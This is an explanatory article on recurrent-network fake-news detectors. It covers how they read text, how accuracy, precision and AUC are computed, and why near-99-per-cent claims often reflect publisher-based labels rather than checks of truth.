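# Fake-news detection with recurrent neural networks: accuracy claims, brittleness and adversarial testing

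## What a fake-news detector decides and how it is scored

A fake-news detector is a program that labels a news item, usually an article or a post, as fake or real, in most cases with a probability attached. Research on fake-news detection grew quickly after the United States presidential election of 2016. One common design is the recurrent neural network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Developers of such networks often report accuracies of 95 per cent or more. How to interpret these figures depends on what the label "fake" stands for and how the detector was tested.

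### What counts as fake

Researchers define fake news differently. *The science of fake news* (Lazer, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes it as fabricated information that copies the form of news but not its editorial process or intent, as on a website that looks like a newspaper but has nobody checking the stories. Computer scientists tend to use a shorter definition. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (Shu, Sliva and colleagues, 2017) defines fake news as "a news article that is intentionally and verifiably false", and writes the detection task as a function F(a) that equals 1 if article a is fake and 0 otherwise. The word "intentionally" excludes honest errors, such as a reporter's wrong casualty figure, and satire that readers can recognise as satire. "Verifiably" excludes conspiracy theories that nobody can confirm or refute.

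Intent is hard to observe, though, so in *A Survey of Fake News*, Zhou and Zafarani (2018) give a broad definition, false news whatever the motive, alongside the narrow one. They say most datasets fit only the broad definition because the labels record whether a claim is false but rarely why someone published it. A detector trained on such labels cannot distinguish lies from mistakes. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* rejects the term "fake news" as inadequate and politicised, and instead classifies items by falseness and harm. Computer scientists still use the term, usually to mean fabricated items presented as news.

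Partisan slant overlaps with falsehood but is not the same thing. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine political publishers. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked each article claim by claim. Of the 299 articles that counted as fake, 291 came from hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) publishers, but those publishers also put out 458 articles that the journalists rated mostly true. A program that flagged every hyperpartisan article would catch nearly all the fakes but also flag even more articles that were mostly true.

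The journalists also quickly found that a fake/real label did not fit their material, since hardly any fake item was entirely false and hardly any real one was flawless. They rated items as mostly true, mixture of true and false, mostly false, or no factual content. Potthast and colleagues then merged the mixtures with the mostly false items to form a "fake" class, in which 212 of the 299 items were mixtures. Every two-way dataset requires a similar decision about where to divide fake from real. *Fake News Detection* (Kuntur, Wróblewska and colleagues, 2025) lists datasets whose scales range from two values to six. Lazer and colleagues, who wanted to measure how common fake news is, preferred to classify publishers rather than individual stories. This takes much less work than checking each article, but it also labels a bad publisher's accurate articles as fake.

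### Three ways to judge an item

A detector can use the text of an item, the behaviour of the people who share and reply to it, or outside evidence about its claims. Zhou and Zafarani treat the credibility of the source as a fourth approach. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) still sort the field by content, social context and evidence, and add the workflow that connects them.

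A recurrent network that takes only an article's text as input is a content-based detector. This approach draws on the Undeutsch hypothesis from forensic psychology, which holds that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. Zhou and Zafarani report that fake political articles contained more swearing, more emotional words and a wider range of verbs than true ones. Text has the practical advantage of being available at publication, before anyone has shared the article. Its weakness is that the writer controls every word and can change style after learning which features the detector uses.

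Social context is harder for a writer to control, because rewording the article does little to change it. The program looks at who passed the item on to whom, how fast, and whether the replies support or dispute it. Zhou and Zafarani cite a study of verified true and false stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, in which the false ones spread faster and farther. However, these signals are only available after an item has started to spread, and Wei and colleagues describe attacks on them, including invented comments and sharing by automated accounts.

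Checking claims against evidence is the only approach that assesses truth directly. In the classic automated version, a program breaks the article into subject-predicate-object statements, such as (Donald Trump, profession, President), and looks each one up in a store of known facts. Because news mostly concerns recent events, its statements are usually missing from the store. The program can treat a missing statement as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption). Newer systems have a large language model search for documents and reason from them, which eases the problem of missing facts, but somebody can plant misleading documents for the search to find.

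### Why the text cannot settle whether a claim is true

In *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues paired each true news item they collected with a fake one. In one pair, the true item announces a Nintendo games console for $299 and the fake one gives the price as $99. Nothing in the wording shows that $99 is wrong, so a reader who does not know the price has to look it up. Some pairs of celebrity stories they gathered from the web differed by little more than a "NOT" in the headline. They matched these stories with less similar ones instead, which made the dataset more varied and probably easier to classify.

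Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this difficulty in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing negations, then trained a strong text-based detector on both the altered and the untouched articles. Its accuracy was 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, when altered articles had two changes each, and 65 per cent when they had ten. In a companion test, where a language model had added a sentence to a news story, human judges did better with outside sources.

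The text can still be a useful clue, because people who make up a story often write differently from people who report one. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used linguistic features to reach accuracies of up to 78 per cent on data where guessing gives 50. How much style helps varies considerably. Potthast and colleagues found that it separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well (an F1 of 0.78, on a scale from 0 to 1 explained below) but fake from real ones poorly (0.46). A network may also have learned some stable facts from its training data, perhaps enough to react to a wrong capital city, but not to a wrong account of yesterday's vote. Mainly, though, a content-based detector measures how closely an item resembles earlier fakes, which works as long as the items that resemble them are also false. Schuster and colleagues argue that language models weaken this connection, because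 a model writes true and false sentences in the same style.

### Training, validation and test sets

A developer divides a collection of labeled articles, say 10,000, into three sets. The network learns from the training set, perhaps 8,000 articles. It outputs a probability for each article, and the training program measures how far that probability is from the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The developer uses a validation set of another 1,000 articles to choose, for example, how large the network should be and when to stop training. The last 1,000 articles are the test set, which the developer doesn't use until the end.

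The separation matters because a large network can memorise its training articles and then score almost perfectly on them without having learned anything that applies to new ones. The validation score cannot serve as the final result either, because when a developer tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best, its score is partly due to luck.

Researchers usually assign articles to the parts at random, which is called a random split. This gives a fair estimate of how well the detector would do on more articles from the same collection. It also puts articles from the same publishers, topics and months in every part. If a single website supplied 500 of the fakes, about 400 would land in the training set and about 50 in the test set.

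When data is scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues divided their data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had served once as the test, and averaged the results. This makes better use of a small collection, but the test articles still come from the same collection as the training articles.

### The confusion matrix and its measures

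Suppose the test set of 1,000 articles holds 200 fakes and 800 real items. These numbers are invented. A confusion matrix counts how the detector's outputs line up with the labels:

| | Detector outputs "fake" | Detector outputs "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label is fake | 150 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 200 |
| Label is real | 30 (false positives, FP) | 770 (true negatives, TN) | 800 |
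| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Shu and colleagues give the standard measures in these terms.

- **Accuracy** is the share of all items that the detector labels correctly: (TP + TN) / all = 920 / 1,000 = 92 per cent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are fake: TP / (TP + FP) = 150 / 180 = 83 per cent.
- **Recall** is the share of fake items that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 150 / 200 = 75 per cent.
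- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79.

So a detector with 92 per cent accuracy misses a quarter of the fakes. Its accuracy is high mainly because 800 of the test articles are real. A program that labelled every article real would score 80 per cent on this test set without catching a single fake. A detector can also achieve high precision by flagging very few articles. If it flagged only the 20 it rated most likely to be fake, and all 20 were fake, its precision would be 100 per cent but its recall would be 10 per cent. F1 guards against this because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two.

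Two papers can report quite different F1 scores for identical results, depending on how they treat the two classes. The 0.79 above is the F1 score with "fake" as the class of interest. The same formula applied to the real articles gives 0.95. Some researchers, including Schuster and colleagues, report the average over both classes, known as macro F1, which here is 0.87.

The false-positive rate also matters to publishers. It is the share of real items that the detector wrongly flags, here FP / (FP + TN) = 30 / 800, or just under 4 per cent. This rate can differ between kinds of article, which a single accuracy figure would hide. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) had four large language models judge news from its text alone. DeepSeek-V3.2's false-positive rate was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8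 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

### The decision threshold and the ROC curve

Most detectors first produce a probability and then compare it with a cut-off, the decision threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector outputs "fake" for every item that scores 0.5 or more. Whoever runs it can move the threshold without retraining anything. For the invented test set, the results might look like this:

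| Threshold | Fakes caught (of 200) | Real items flagged (of 800) | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 120 | 60% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 30 | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 110 | 8 | 93% | 55% | 90% |

The best row depends on how the detector will be used, so test results alone, including the highest accuracy, cannot determine it. A newsroom that sends flagged items to a human checker might choose the first row, because the checker can reject false alarms. A platform that removes items automatically has reason to prefer the last.

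The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, with a point for each threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every fake item ranks above every real one. If straight lines join the three points from the table to each other and to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, the area is about 0.92. There are 200 × 800 = 160,000 possible pairs of one fake and one real item, so the detector would rank roughly 147,000 pairs correctly.

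Shu and colleagues recommend AUC for datasets with far more real items than fake ones, since a program cannot raise it by labeling everything real. But AUC does not depend on the proportion of fakes, so it does not show how far precision falls when fakes are rare.

### Distribution shift and adversarial examples

All these measures describe how a detector performs on the test set, but the articles it is used on later may differ from those in the test set, accidentally or deliberately.

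A distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later used on. Kuntur and colleagues attribute such shifts to new topics, narratives and formats. For instance, an email filter trained on last year's spam may miss a scam about a tax rebate introduced this year.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to change the detector's answer without changing the correct answer. For example, a spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" hopes the filter will miss the words but readers will still understand them.

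## How a recurrent network reads an article and labels it

How a detector reacts to a new topic or an altered word depends on how it turns text into a probability. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) describe a small recurrent detector in enough detail to show how it processes an article. It is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes text both forwards and backwards and controls what it keeps in memory. They built it as one of the test targets for BODEGA, their benchmark of how well such programs withstand deliberate edits, and trained a separate copy for each of four tasks. The copy that labels whole news articles comes closest to a fake-news detector, although its labels record the publisher's bias, not whether the article is true.

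### From text to word vectors

Suppose an article begins "Mayor secretly sells city reservoir to foreign bank". A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The BODEGA network uses the tokeniser of BERT, a widely used language model, in a version that converts all text to lower case. "US" and "us" therefore become the same token, and any capitals in a headline are lost. The tokeniser's vocabulary has 30,522 entries, according to Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models. Common words have their own entries, but the tokeniser breaks a misspelling such as "reservior" into shorter pieces that are in the vocabulary.

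The network works with numbers, so each vocabulary entry has a row in a table containing its word vector, a list of 32 numbers. These numbers start out random. Training adjusts them, and tokens that indicate the same label tend to end up with similar vectors. If all eight words of the headline have their own entries, the network receives eight vectors, in order.

The network accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words of English. The program cuts longer articles to that length and pads shorter ones with blank tokens.

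### The recurrent update

The running summary that a recurrent network keeps is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates after each token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Call Attention to Rumors*, give the standard update:

h_t = tanh(U x_t + W h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the vector of the current token and h_(t−1) is the summary after the previous token. U and W are grids of weights, and b is a list of offsets. The network learns these numbers, called parameters, in training. The function tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses the same U, W and b at every step, so a longer article needs more steps but no extra parameters.

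As a small example of the formula, suppose the summary and each word vector are single numbers, with U = 1, W = 0.5 and b = 0, and three words have the values 0.8, 0.1 and −0.4. The summary starts at 0. It becomes tanh(0.8) = 0.66 after the first word, tanh(0.1 + 0.5 × 0.66) = 0.41 after the second, and −0.19 after the third. With the words in reverse order, it ends at 0.64. The result depends on word order, which a simple word count would ignore, and the last word affects it most.

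### Why early words are hard to learn from

Training makes the network favour the last words even more. To improve the network, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. To calculate an early word's influence, it multiplies together one factor for every later step. In the miniature network this factor is W × (1 − h_t²), which is never more than 0.5, so the product at least halves with each later step.

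Repeated multiplication soon produces extreme values. If every factor were 0.9, the product after 100 steps would be about 0.00003, and the training program would adjust almost nothing in response to the early word. If every factor were 1.1, the product would be nearly 14,000, and the adjustments would be far too large. Researchers call these problems vanishing and exploding gradients. For a news article of several hundred tokens, a vanishing gradient means that a simple recurrent network learns little from the headline if it reads the headline first. Chen and colleagues say they used a different recurrent unit, the LSTM, for this reason.

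### The LSTM and the GRU

LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design from 1997. It adds a second list of numbers, the cell state, which works as a memory. Three gates control the cell state, each a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step from the current token and the previous summary. The equations below follow the *LSTM* page in the manual for PyTorch, the software library used for the BODEGA network, but merge each pair of offsets into one. The function σ, the sigmoid, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The last column works through one step for a single memory number whose old value is 0.5.

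| Quantity | Equation | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_(t−1) + b_f) | share of the old memory to keep | 0.9 |
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i) | share of the new content to add | 0.2 |
| Candidate | g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_(t−1) + b_g) | the new content | 1.0 |
| Output gate | o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_(t−1) + b_o) | share of the memory to pass on | 0.5 |
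| Cell state | c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × g_t | the updated memory | 0.65 |
| Hidden state | h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t) | the updated summary | 0.29 |

The new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. The output is 0.5 × tanh(0.65) = 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.29. (A candidate of exactly 1.0 is a rounded value, since tanh only approaches 1.)

The LSTM design eases the gradient problem because it carries old memory forward by multiplying it by the forget gate. The gradient along that path is therefore multiplied by the forget gate at each step, and the network can learn to hold the gate close to 1. Small departures from 1 compound over a long text. With a constant forget gate of 0.9, only 35 per cent of a stored value survives ten steps. Over 500 steps, a gate of 0.99 preserves less than 1 per cent, while a gate of 0.999 preserves 61 per cent. An LSTM can therefore carry a signal from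 the headline to the end of an article, but only if the network has learned to keep the gate almost fully open.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler alternative. It has no separate cell state. In the version that Song, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *CED*, write out, a single update gate z_t blends the old summary with the candidate:

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × g_t

With an old value of 0.5, a candidate of 1.0 and an update gate of 0.2, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.60. The two shares always add up to 1, whereas an LSTM sets them independently (0.9 and 0.2 in the table). A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old summary goes into the candidate. *Ensemble Deep Learning on Time-Series Representation of Tweets for Rumor Detection* (Kotteti, Dong and Qian, 2020) points out that the GRU has no output gate, so it needs fewer parameters. It has three sets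 of weights, compared with four in the LSTM.

### Reading in both directions

A bidirectional network runs two recurrent networks over the same text. One reads from the first token to the last, so its state at step t depends on its state at step t−1. The other reads backwards, so its state at step t depends on its state at step t+1. Each has its own weights, which doubles the number of recurrent parameters. Kotteti and colleagues warn that this makes it easier for the network to memorise its training data.

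The usual argument for reading an article in both directions is that a word's meaning often depends on what follows. In "the mayor sold the reservoir, according to a satirical website", the last words change how a reader should take the first ones. Reading in both directions also helps a classifier that uses only the final summaries. The forward network finishes at the end of the article and the backward network finishes at the headline and opening, so each has more recently processed the information that the other has lost.

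In the BODEGA network, each reading direction has a summary of 128 numbers. The program joins the two final summaries into one list of 256 numbers that represents the whole article.

### From the summary to a probability

The output layer turns the 256 numbers into two scores, one for each label. For each score, it multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If the score for "fake" is 1.2 and the score for "real" is −0.3, the probability of "fake" is e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^−0.3) = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels the article "fake".

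Przybyła and colleagues put the size of the whole network at about one million parameters. Their description makes it possible to work out where these are:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word table | 30,522 × 32 | 976,704 |
| Forward LSTM | 4 × 128 × (32 + 128 + 2) | 82,944 |
| Backward LSTM | the same | 82,944 |
| Output layer | 2 × 256 + 2 | 514 |
| Total | | 1,143,106 |

The factor 4 stands for the three gates and the candidate, and the 2 in the brackets stands for the paired offsets that PyTorch stores. About 85 per cent of the parameters are in the word table and less than 15 per cent deal with word order and context, so most of what this detector stores is information about individual tokens. The number of parameters does not measure influence, however, because the recurrent weights act at every step while a row of the table is used only when its token appears.

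### What training rewards

For two labels, the standard measure of the network's error is cross-entropy. If y is 1 for an article labelled fake and 0 for one labelled real, and p is the network's probability of "fake", the loss for that article is:

loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

For an article labelled fake, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one. The program computes the gradient of the loss and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Przybyła and colleagues did this in batches of 32 articles and went through their 60,235 training articles ten times, making nearly 19,000 updates.

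The formula contains only the label and the network's output, with no term for whether the article is true. If someone relabelled the same articles by whether they appeared on a Tuesday, the same program would train the same network to predict that instead, as far as the wording allowed. Truth can affect the result only through the labels, and only if true and false articles differ in their wording.

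The BODEGA news data labels every article from a hyperpartisan publisher "non-credible", so the loss penalises the network for giving a low score even to accurate reports from those publishers. An output of 0.82 is therefore an estimate of how often articles with similar wording carried that label in the training data, not the probability that the story is false.

### Reading the posts about a story

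Researchers have also applied recurrent networks to the posts that people write about a story as it spreads. The network processes batches of posts in chronological order and may label the story without receiving the article. Most of these researchers use the term "rumours" for stories that circulate without confirmation, some of which turn out to be true.

Ma, Gao and colleagues introduced the method in *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). Earlier programs relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as an account's follower count. Ma and colleagues reasoned that people dispute a doubtful claim gradually, over many posts, and that a network with a memory could gather this evidence. They grouped the posts about each event into time intervals and gave the network a list of tf-idf values for each interval. These values measure how often each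 word occurs in a text, with less weight for words that are common everywhere. Ma and colleagues report that gated units and additional layers improved the results, and that the network beat programs with hand-made features in accuracy and speed.

One difficulty is that the posts repeat each other. Chen and colleagues observed that more than 80 per cent of users reposted the original news with only a very short comment. Their network of 2017 therefore adds an attention mechanism, a set of weights that the network computes to give some parts of the input more influence than others. They grouped the posts in batches of 50 and tracked the 10,000 most frequent words. After each batch, the network calculates a weight for every word from its current summary:

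a_(t+1)[i] = exp(w_i · h_t) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h_t)

The weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each word value in the next batch by its weight, adds the results, and feeds the sum as the next input into a stack of three LSTM layers. It can thus give more weight to a word such as "really?" late in a discussion than at the start.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a rumour that a school principal had banned the Pledge of Allegiance, Santa and Thanksgiving. Words expressing doubt, questions or anger mostly received more weight than words about the event itself. The researchers selected this single example, and a high weight does not prove that a word decided the label. But the pattern fits the idea behind the method, since readers' doubts may carry over from one story to the next better than names and places do.

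CSI (Ruchansky, Seo and Liu, 2017) also uses the behaviour of users. Its name comes from its three modules, Capture, Score and Integrate.

- **Capture** is an LSTM that moves through the life of a story hour by hour. For each hour with activity, it receives the number of posts, the time since the last activity, a numerical summary of the users involved and a vector for the text of their posts.
- **Score** rates the users. It starts from a network of accounts in which the link between two users is stronger the more stories they have both posted about. The module compresses each user's links into 50 numbers and computes from them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
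- **Integrate** averages the scores of everyone who posted about the story, attaches this average to the output of Capture and computes the probability that the story is fake.

All three modules learn together from the story labels, so nobody has to label the users. To check the user scores, Ruchansky and colleagues compared them with the share of each user's activity that concerned fake stories. The correlation was about 0.5 on both Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. Accounts with high scores were also among the first to post about fake stories. On Twitter, adding user information raised accuracy from 85.4 to 89.2 per cent.

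CSI is also small, mainly because its inputs are so compact. It has about 52,000 parameters, compared with 621,000 for a two-layer GRU of the kind Ma and colleagues used. Its dependence on accounts is a weakness, however, because Score learns from groups of users who repeatedly post about the same stories and gets almost no information from a new account.

A network that reads posts about a story has to wait for them to appear. To shorten the wait, Song and colleagues used a network that produces a probability after every ten reposts and learns to settle on an answer as early as it can without later reversing it. They report that this cut the time to a decision by more than 85 per cent. Kotteti and colleagues left out the text and gave their recurrent networks only the number of reactions in each time interval, which programs can collect immediately and easily. Rewording doesn't affect such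 a detector, but its only evidence about a story is how the number of reactions changes over time.

### Where the text-only design is exposed

A content-based detector has none of this context. The BODEGA network starts from random numbers and learns about language only from its training articles. If a token never occurs in them, its row in the word table keeps its initial random values. The name of a politician who becomes known after training may be split into fragments that appeared in training only as parts of other words. Some attacks exploit this dependence on training by changing a letter or two in an important word, so that people can still read it but the detector has not learned it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a single "unknown" token for all characters that the tokeniser cannot represent, so the network cannot distinguish between them.

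The 512-token limit also cuts text from long articles. Programs usually keep only the beginning, so a 1,000-word report loses more than half its text. A false claim in the second half then has no effect on the output, and neither does a paragraph there that corrects a claim made in the first half.

Like any content-based detector, the network also cannot look anything up. It can respond to the word "secretly" in the reservoir headline if that word was more common in one class of training articles, but it cannot check whether the sale took place.

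### The move to transformers

A transformer compares each token directly with every other token, so it doesn't need a running summary to carry information from the headline to the last sentence. Developers first train these models on large amounts of general text. BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words. To build a detector, a developer then only has to continue the training on labelled articles, which is called fine-tuning.

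In the BODEGA tests, fine-tuned BERT scored higher than the BiLSTM on all four tasks, by 5 to 18 points of F1. Przybyła and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge BERT gained from general text, which they say helps most where labelled data is scarce. This explanation fits the narrow gap on news articles (0.71 against 0.75), where there was plenty of text to learn from. It fits less well with the widest gap in points (0.75 against 0.94), which appeared on the task with the most training examples, deciding whether a Wikipedia passage supported a claim. That gap is probably wide because the task requires matching words in the claim with words in the passage, which a transformer does directly and a BiLSTM has to do through its summary. Google's much larger Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, improved on BERT by about four points at most.

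Some of the old limits remain. The settings on Hugging Face's page for this version of BERT, *bert-base-uncased*, also limit input to 512 tokens and convert it to lower case. Fine-tuning also typically minimises the same cross-entropy loss on the same labels.

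## The accuracy claims and the datasets behind them

Recurrent networks and transformers both learn to reproduce the labels in a dataset, so a reported accuracy depends on both the network and the dataset, and often more on the dataset. In *Fake News Detection using Bi-directional LSTM-Recurrent Neural Network*, Bahad, Saxena and Kamal (2019) trained four kinds of network on two collections of news articles from the dataset-sharing website Kaggle. Their BiLSTM labelled 91.1 per cent of the test articles correctly in the first collection and 98.8 per cent in the second. Within each collection, the BiLSTM, a one-directional LSTM and a convolutional network (which detects short patterns of words) differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

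### The reported figures

Several other teams report accuracy close to 99 per cent. Sahin, Tang and Al-Ramahi (2022) give 99 and 96 per cent for an LSTM on two public datasets. *A Regularized LSTM Method for Detecting Fake News Articles* (2024) reports raising an LSTM's accuracy from 94 to 98 per cent through tuning and techniques that discourage memorising the training data. Khan, Basheer and Tabrez Quasim (2026), in *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Framework with Semantic Encoding and Syntax-Aware LSTM*, feed a transformer's output into an LSTM and report 99 per cent on WELFake, a collection of about 72,000 news items.

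At the low end, Roy, Basak and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Framework for Fake News Detection and Classification*, report 42.7 per cent accuracy for a BiLSTM on LIAR, a dataset of short political statements with six possible ratings. The table also includes CSI, the network described earlier that processes the posts about a story and scores the users who share it. Some cells contain a dash because abstracts and summaries often omit the split or the source of the labels.

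| Network | Dataset | Basis of the labels | Split (training, validation, test) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, Bahad and colleagues | First Kaggle set, 6,335 articles | Not stated | 60:20:20 | 91.1% |
| BiLSTM, Bahad and colleagues | Second Kaggle set, 4,009 articles | Not stated | 60:20:20 | 98.8% |
| LSTM, Sahin and colleagues | Two public news datasets | – | – | 99% and 96% |
| LSTM, *A Regularized LSTM Method for Detecting Fake News Articles* | 44,919 articles, probably ISOT | Probably the publisher | – | 94%, later 98% |
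| Transformer with LSTM, Khan and colleagues | WELFake | Taken over from older datasets | – | 99% |
| CSI, Ruchansky and colleagues | Stories on Twitter and on Weibo | Verdict on each story | – | 89.2% and 95.3% |
| BiLSTM, Roy and colleagues | LIAR, 12,819 statements | Fact-checkers' rating of each statement | Fixed: 10,269, 1,284 and 1,266 | 42.7% |

Small differences in accuracy mean little. Bahad and colleagues conclude that reading in both directions is significantly more effective than reading in one, but on their first dataset the one-directional LSTM labelled five more of the 1,267 test articles correctly than the BiLSTM did. On the second, the BiLSTM was ahead by one article out of 802. A different random choice of test articles could easily reverse either result, because the 95 per cent margin of error for accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points on the first dataset and 0.8 on the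 second.

Their plain recurrent network, which has no gates, reached 78.2 per cent on the first dataset. It classified 163 fewer articles correctly than the BiLSTM, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The same design scored 96.4 per cent on the second dataset, a larger gain than adding gates produced on the first.

### Labels on articles and labels on publishers

The ISOT corpus is probably the best-known source of scores near 99 per cent. Its creators collected about 45,000 articles, taking the real ones from Reuters and the fake ones from websites that fact-checkers or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. Each article's label therefore depends on its publisher, so an accurate report from a flagged website counts as fake.

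*A Regularized LSTM Method for Detecting Fake News Articles* probably uses the ISOT corpus. The abstract lists 23,502 fake and 21,417 accurate articles, each with a title, text, subject and date, which fits ISOT in size and layout. It also says the data comes from "diverse sources", but if the data is ISOT, that is true only of the fake articles, since every real one comes from a single agency. Varalakshmi and Ashok Kumar (2025), in *Enhancing Fake News Detection by Attention-Based BiLSTM and Hybrid Whale-Multi-Verse Optimization*, also tested their network on a Kaggle dataset credited to the creators of ISOT.

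The origin of other Kaggle datasets is harder to establish, because anyone can upload a file and the description may be short. In the first dataset that Bahad and colleagues used, each article has a number, a title, a text and a REAL or FAKE label. The second also includes the web address. Bahad and colleagues do not explain who decided which articles were fake, or on what grounds.

Researchers often build fake-news datasets by combining two collections. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project that took its fake articles from a Kaggle dataset and its authentic ones from Signal Media, a news archive. The Kaggle articles came from websites that a browser extension had tagged as untrustworthy, so here too the labels are based on the publisher. Fake and real articles in such a dataset differ in where they came from and who collected them, as well as in whether they are true.

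WELFake combines four older collections to offer more varied text. Merging makes it harder for a network to succeed by recognising one news agency, but it keeps the original labels, however they were produced. Kumar, S. and colleagues (2026) merge ten public datasets in *FakeDiverse a curated multi-source news corpus for context-aware fake news detection*.

In LIAR, each claim has its own label. Editors at the fact-checking website PolitiFact rated the statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, as true, mostly true, half true, barely true, false or "pants on fire", their term for a blatant lie. One politician can have statements in all six classes. Each entry also lists the speaker's name, job, party and home state, where the statement was made, and how often the editors had given that speaker each of the lower ratings.

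FA-KES, a small dataset of articles about the war in Syria, also has labels on individual articles. Its creators compared the casualties, places and dates in each report with a human-rights group's records. A report counts as fake if its details conflict with those records, whoever published it.

The rumour datasets label whole stories. For their Twitter set, Ma and colleagues took stories that the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated and collected the posts about each one. For Weibo, they used the platform's service for reporting rumours. The labels in both sets come close to a direct check of truth, but they cover only stories that somebody thought worth reporting or investigating. PHEME, another set of Twitter rumours, has a third label, "unverified", as Kuntur and colleagues note. Researchers whose detector must choose between fake and real have to leave these stories out or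 assign them to one of the two classes.

### Why similar networks score 99 and 43 per cent

Part of the gap between LIAR and the Kaggle sets is arithmetic. A program that gave every LIAR test statement the most common rating, half true, would be right 265 times out of 1,266, or 20.9 per cent. On either of Bahad and colleagues' test sets, the same trick would score 52.6 per cent. A fairer comparison is how many of this trivial program's errors the network removes:

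| BiLSTM tested on | Errors of the trivial program | Errors of the BiLSTM | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Kaggle set | 380 | 10 | 97% |
| First Kaggle set | 601 | 113 | 81% |
| LIAR | 1,001 | 726 | 27% |

The gap narrows but remains large, partly because LIAR's neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart. Roy and colleagues found that their networks mostly confused neighbouring ratings, such as true and mostly true, and these mistakes lower accuracy as much as any other error. Their BiLSTM recognised only 14 per cent of the statements rated true, although it was right 88 per cent of the time when it chose that rating.

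LIAR's statements are also short, averaging 17 words. PolitiFact rated one of them, "Almost 100,000 people left Puerto Rico last year", mostly true. Changing the number to 300,000 would make the statement wrong without affecting its style. A news article of several hundred words contains more clues about its writer.

The main reason is probably how the labels were assigned. If all the real articles come from one group of publishers and all the fakes from another, any difference between the groups can help the network, including their usual topics and layout. An audit of ISOT, described in the next section, shows how much such clues can help. These clues are much weaker when editors rate individual statements by the same politicians.

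Results on FA-KES support this explanation. Nasir, Khan and Varlamis (2021) tested a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on both ISOT and FA-KES. It labelled almost every ISOT article correctly but did only modestly better than guessing on FA-KES. Both datasets contain full-length news articles and use two labels, so neither short texts nor a six-point scale can explain the difference. Dataset size may explain some of it, since FA-KES has fewer than a thousand articles.

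Even for its 42.7 per cent on LIAR, the BiLSTM received data on the speaker, including the earlier ratings, as well as the text. The best network in the paper that introduced LIAR (Wang, 2017) had similar data and reached 27.4 per cent, according to Roy and colleagues. That is about six points better than always answering "half true".

### Why researchers rely on benchmark accuracy

Even at an optimistic ten minutes per article, one fact-checker would need 7,500 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to label 45,000 articles. Deciding which websites to distrust takes far less time, and lists of such websites already exist. Kuntur and colleagues likewise note that manual labelling is accurate but laborious, while crowdsourcing and automatic labelling can handle large collections but sometimes lower the quality.

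Once a labelled dataset exists, testing another network on it costs almost nothing. Bahad and colleagues ran all their experiments on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Testing a detector on this week's news means paying people to check the stories, and the result is out of date by the time anyone wants to repeat the test.

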